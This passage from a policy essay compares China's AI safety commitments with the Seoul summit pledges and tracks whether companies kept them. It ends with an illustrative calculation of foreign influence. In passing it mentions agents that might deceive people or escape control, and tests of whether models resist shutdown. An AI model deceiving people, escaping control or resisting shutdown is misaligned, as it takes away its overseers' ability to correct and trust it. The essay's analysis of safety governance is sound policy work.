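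On 24 December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that works closely with CAICT, announced a Chinese set of AI Safety Commitments. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has the full text in English, which makes it possible to compare the two:

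| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds beyond which severe risks are intolerable | "Realistic" safety baselines |
| A model that exceeds the limit | Do not develop or deploy it if safeguards fail | No promise |
| Publication | A safety framework by the summit in France | General disclosure of safety measures, with no deadline |
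| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming before release, with a focus on reliability in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | Not mentioned | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Agents and robots | Not mentioned | Research on their risks, including "uncontrollable elements" |

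Some passages in the Seoul and Chinese pledges are too similar to be a coincidence. In Seoul, companies promised to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The Chinese companies promised clear information about a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups also promised to use AI to help with the greatest challenges facing the world or society. Singer concludes there are good reasons to believe Seoul "directly inspired" the Chinese pledge.

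However, the form of the pledge has Chinese origins. Years before Seoul, AIIA had drafted a "joint pledge" on self-discipline, which appears in English in New America's *Translation*. Singer writes that recommendations from AIIA's working groups in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance therefore used a familiar Chinese method to introduce partly foreign content.

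CAICT's next step is the best evidence of imitation in either case. It asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and to share their methods for evaluating risk. According to AI Safety in China, the written request referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which are the companies' own policies for handling dangerous models. Both documents were publicly available online.

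The largest omission is the thresholds, which matter more for catastrophic risk than any other part of the Seoul text. Singer suggests that strict limits looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI. Similarly, in the CnAISDA case, the organisers copied the institution but not its testing.

In July 2025, CAICT and other CnAISDA members released an updated text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. CAICT presented it as adding international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. The new text is stronger on misuse because it adds a promise to assess how people could abuse AI in high-risk situations. But it is weaker on loss of control, since it drops the reference to "uncontrollable elements" in agents. Like the earlier text, it has no thresholds.

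### Have the companies kept their promises?

The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not meet the deadline. MiniMax and 01.AI had joined Zhipu just before the Paris summit in February 2025, when new signatories were added to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) without a public announcement. In October, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

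The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) listed Zhipu's framework as published and partly carried out. The institute's July 2026 index, which covers evidence up to 3 June, listed it as unpublished. The later entry is probably right, because it agrees with Elmgren and colleagues, and the institute's reviewers urged Zhipu to publish a framework.

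Zhipu's other promises support the same conclusion. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. In December the company indicated it was working on a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute. Seven months later the institute's reviewers gave it an F for existential safety and described reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

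Compliance with the Chinese pledge is harder to judge because its promises are vaguer. Elmgren and colleagues counted DeepSeek's absence from the July 2025 update as a bad sign. A reader commented on their article that the update was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the original pledge. The reader seems right about the update, since research institutions released it and the published text lists no company signatories. The disclosures may show real work, but they are the companies' own accounts.

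The pledge has not visibly led to regulation either. According to ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who advises on AI policy, says that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers to act ethically and report to the government promptly.

DeepSeek came closest to what the organisers in Seoul had wanted, although it never signed their text. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that DeepSeek had no published framework, but on 3 December the company released a summary of its safety policy. Liu explains that DeepSeek will check its stronger models against red lines, which are absent from the Chinese pledge it did sign. Regulation and growing AI abilities probably prompted the policy, so it is weak evidence that either the Seoul text or the Chinese pledge worked.

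Companies outside China have broken promises too. France's Mistral also signed in Seoul but had not published a framework by June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published one, but the Future of Life Institute found that they had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line.

### Other explanations

The wish for a seat in global talks explains CnAISDA best. The association had an English-only website and made its debut at a foreign summit. This motive explains the Chinese pledge less well, because a company that wanted recognition abroad would have gained more by signing the Seoul text, as MiniMax and 01.AI did. The pledge did give AIIA and CAICT something to show foreign visitors, and CAICT reported that the visitors praised it highly.

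Problems at home better explain the attention to agents. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang 2026) describes Chinese regulators as stepping in when a technology begins to cause "tangible social concerns", starting with recommendation algorithms. In July 2024 the state news agency Xinhua published an article on agents that might deceive people or escape control, and late that year CAICT and AIIA held workshops on the subject, according to *AI Safety in China*. The pledge then included agents, which the Seoul text doesn't mention. Chinese officials also didn't need foreigners to tell them about faults in Chinese products, because CAICT was finding them. In its tests, one reasoning model released in 2025 produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to provoke it.

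Stronger Chinese models could also have changed China's positions. Singer and Sheehan find that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, depending on how advanced China believes its technology is and how its economy is doing. But both the pledge and the plans for a safety institute came before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so R1's success can't explain either. Stronger models are a better explanation for changes in 2026, because a company whose models are as dangerous as anyone's has more reason to write a policy for them. By June DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department, and Zhipu's newest model had closed the gap with the best American ones, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

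These explanations are compatible. Domestic worries may have put a subject on the agenda, and a foreign text may then have provided convenient wording. But for both CnAISDA and the pledge, imitation explains the details that the domestic motives do not.

### Influence by example

Chinese institutions can copy foreign AI policies and tools without meeting the people who made them. CAICT could read OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies online. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for frontier risks in 2025, it used Inspect, a good piece of evaluation software that Britain's AI Security Institute had built and made available.

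For some purposes, better safety policy in the West could replace direct engagement with China. A funder that wants Chinese developers to test whether their models resist shutdown could pay for a workshop in Beijing, or it could help a European regulator write a clear test that CAICT might later adopt. The European test would be useful even if nobody in China copied it. It would not require a Chinese partner or police approval, and American hawks would find it harder to attack.

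Setting an example has weaknesses as a way to influence China. Chinese organisers choose what to copy, and in both cases they left out the parts that would have constrained developers. Western countries also have to keep setting the example. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, after Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Anthropic's policy contained a weaker commitment to pausing in 2026 than the year before. But approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe led several Western companies to publish fuller frameworks.

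Excluding China from other countries' safety work can make it less likely to follow their example. Geopolitechs reports that members of the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the network of safety institutes as an American attempt to set testing standards without China. Some Chinese experts feared that China would respond with rival standards. If it had, the institutes' work would have had less influence in China, however good it was.

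Direct contact may also achieve things that setting an example can't. The approach to Chinese companies before Seoul led one of them, Zhipu, to promise real thresholds, while the text that Chinese organisers adapted by themselves had none. But Zhipu hasn't published a framework, so this is a weak argument for contact so far. Contact probably adds more when the work is technical, because an engineer trying to reproduce a test can ask questions that the published version doesn't answer.

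### An illustrative calculation

A calculation shows why small effects are hard to detect. Suppose a foreign organisation wants a Chinese agency to adopt a particular safety measure. Four steps must succeed, and each figure below is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have. The figures are only illustrative.

| Step | Illustrative chance | How far the evidence constrains it |
|---|---|---|
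| The organisation gains access to a well-connected expert or official | 0.5 | Fairly well |
| The message reaches someone who can decide | 0.3 | Slightly |
| The decision differs from the counterfactual | 0.2 | Hardly at all |
| Someone carries out the decision | 0.5 | Somewhat |

The chance of success is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5%. If the third figure is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the chance falls to about 0.4%.

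The figure for access is the easiest to check, since meetings and signatures leave public records. Half is probably too low for a respected scientist who wants to meet a Tsinghua professor, and too high for anyone who wants to meet DeepSeek engineers. The second figure is more uncertain because official summaries of meetings with senior officials contain little detail, and Chinese advisers' internal reports are secret.

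The Seoul commitments give a rough check on the last figure, 0.5. Three Chinese companies signed them, and by October 2025 none had done what it promised. If each had an independent 50% chance of complying, all three would fail one time in eight. So 0.5 is possible, but it looks optimistic for voluntary promises. Companies would probably comply more often with a binding Chinese rule.

The third figure matters most and is the hardest to estimate. The evidence is compatible with 0.2, 0.05 or something lower. CnAISDA and the pledge can't narrow this range, because they attract attention for resembling foreign models, while attempts that changed nothing usually leave no document to study. Neither case shows that a private message changed a decision, since the foreign influence came mostly from public institutions and texts.

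Outsiders don't need access to influence China by example, because the policy is published. This raises the first figure to 100%, and the chance of success doubles to 3% if the other figures stay the same. But this assumes that a Western government or company has already adopted the policy, which may be the hardest step.
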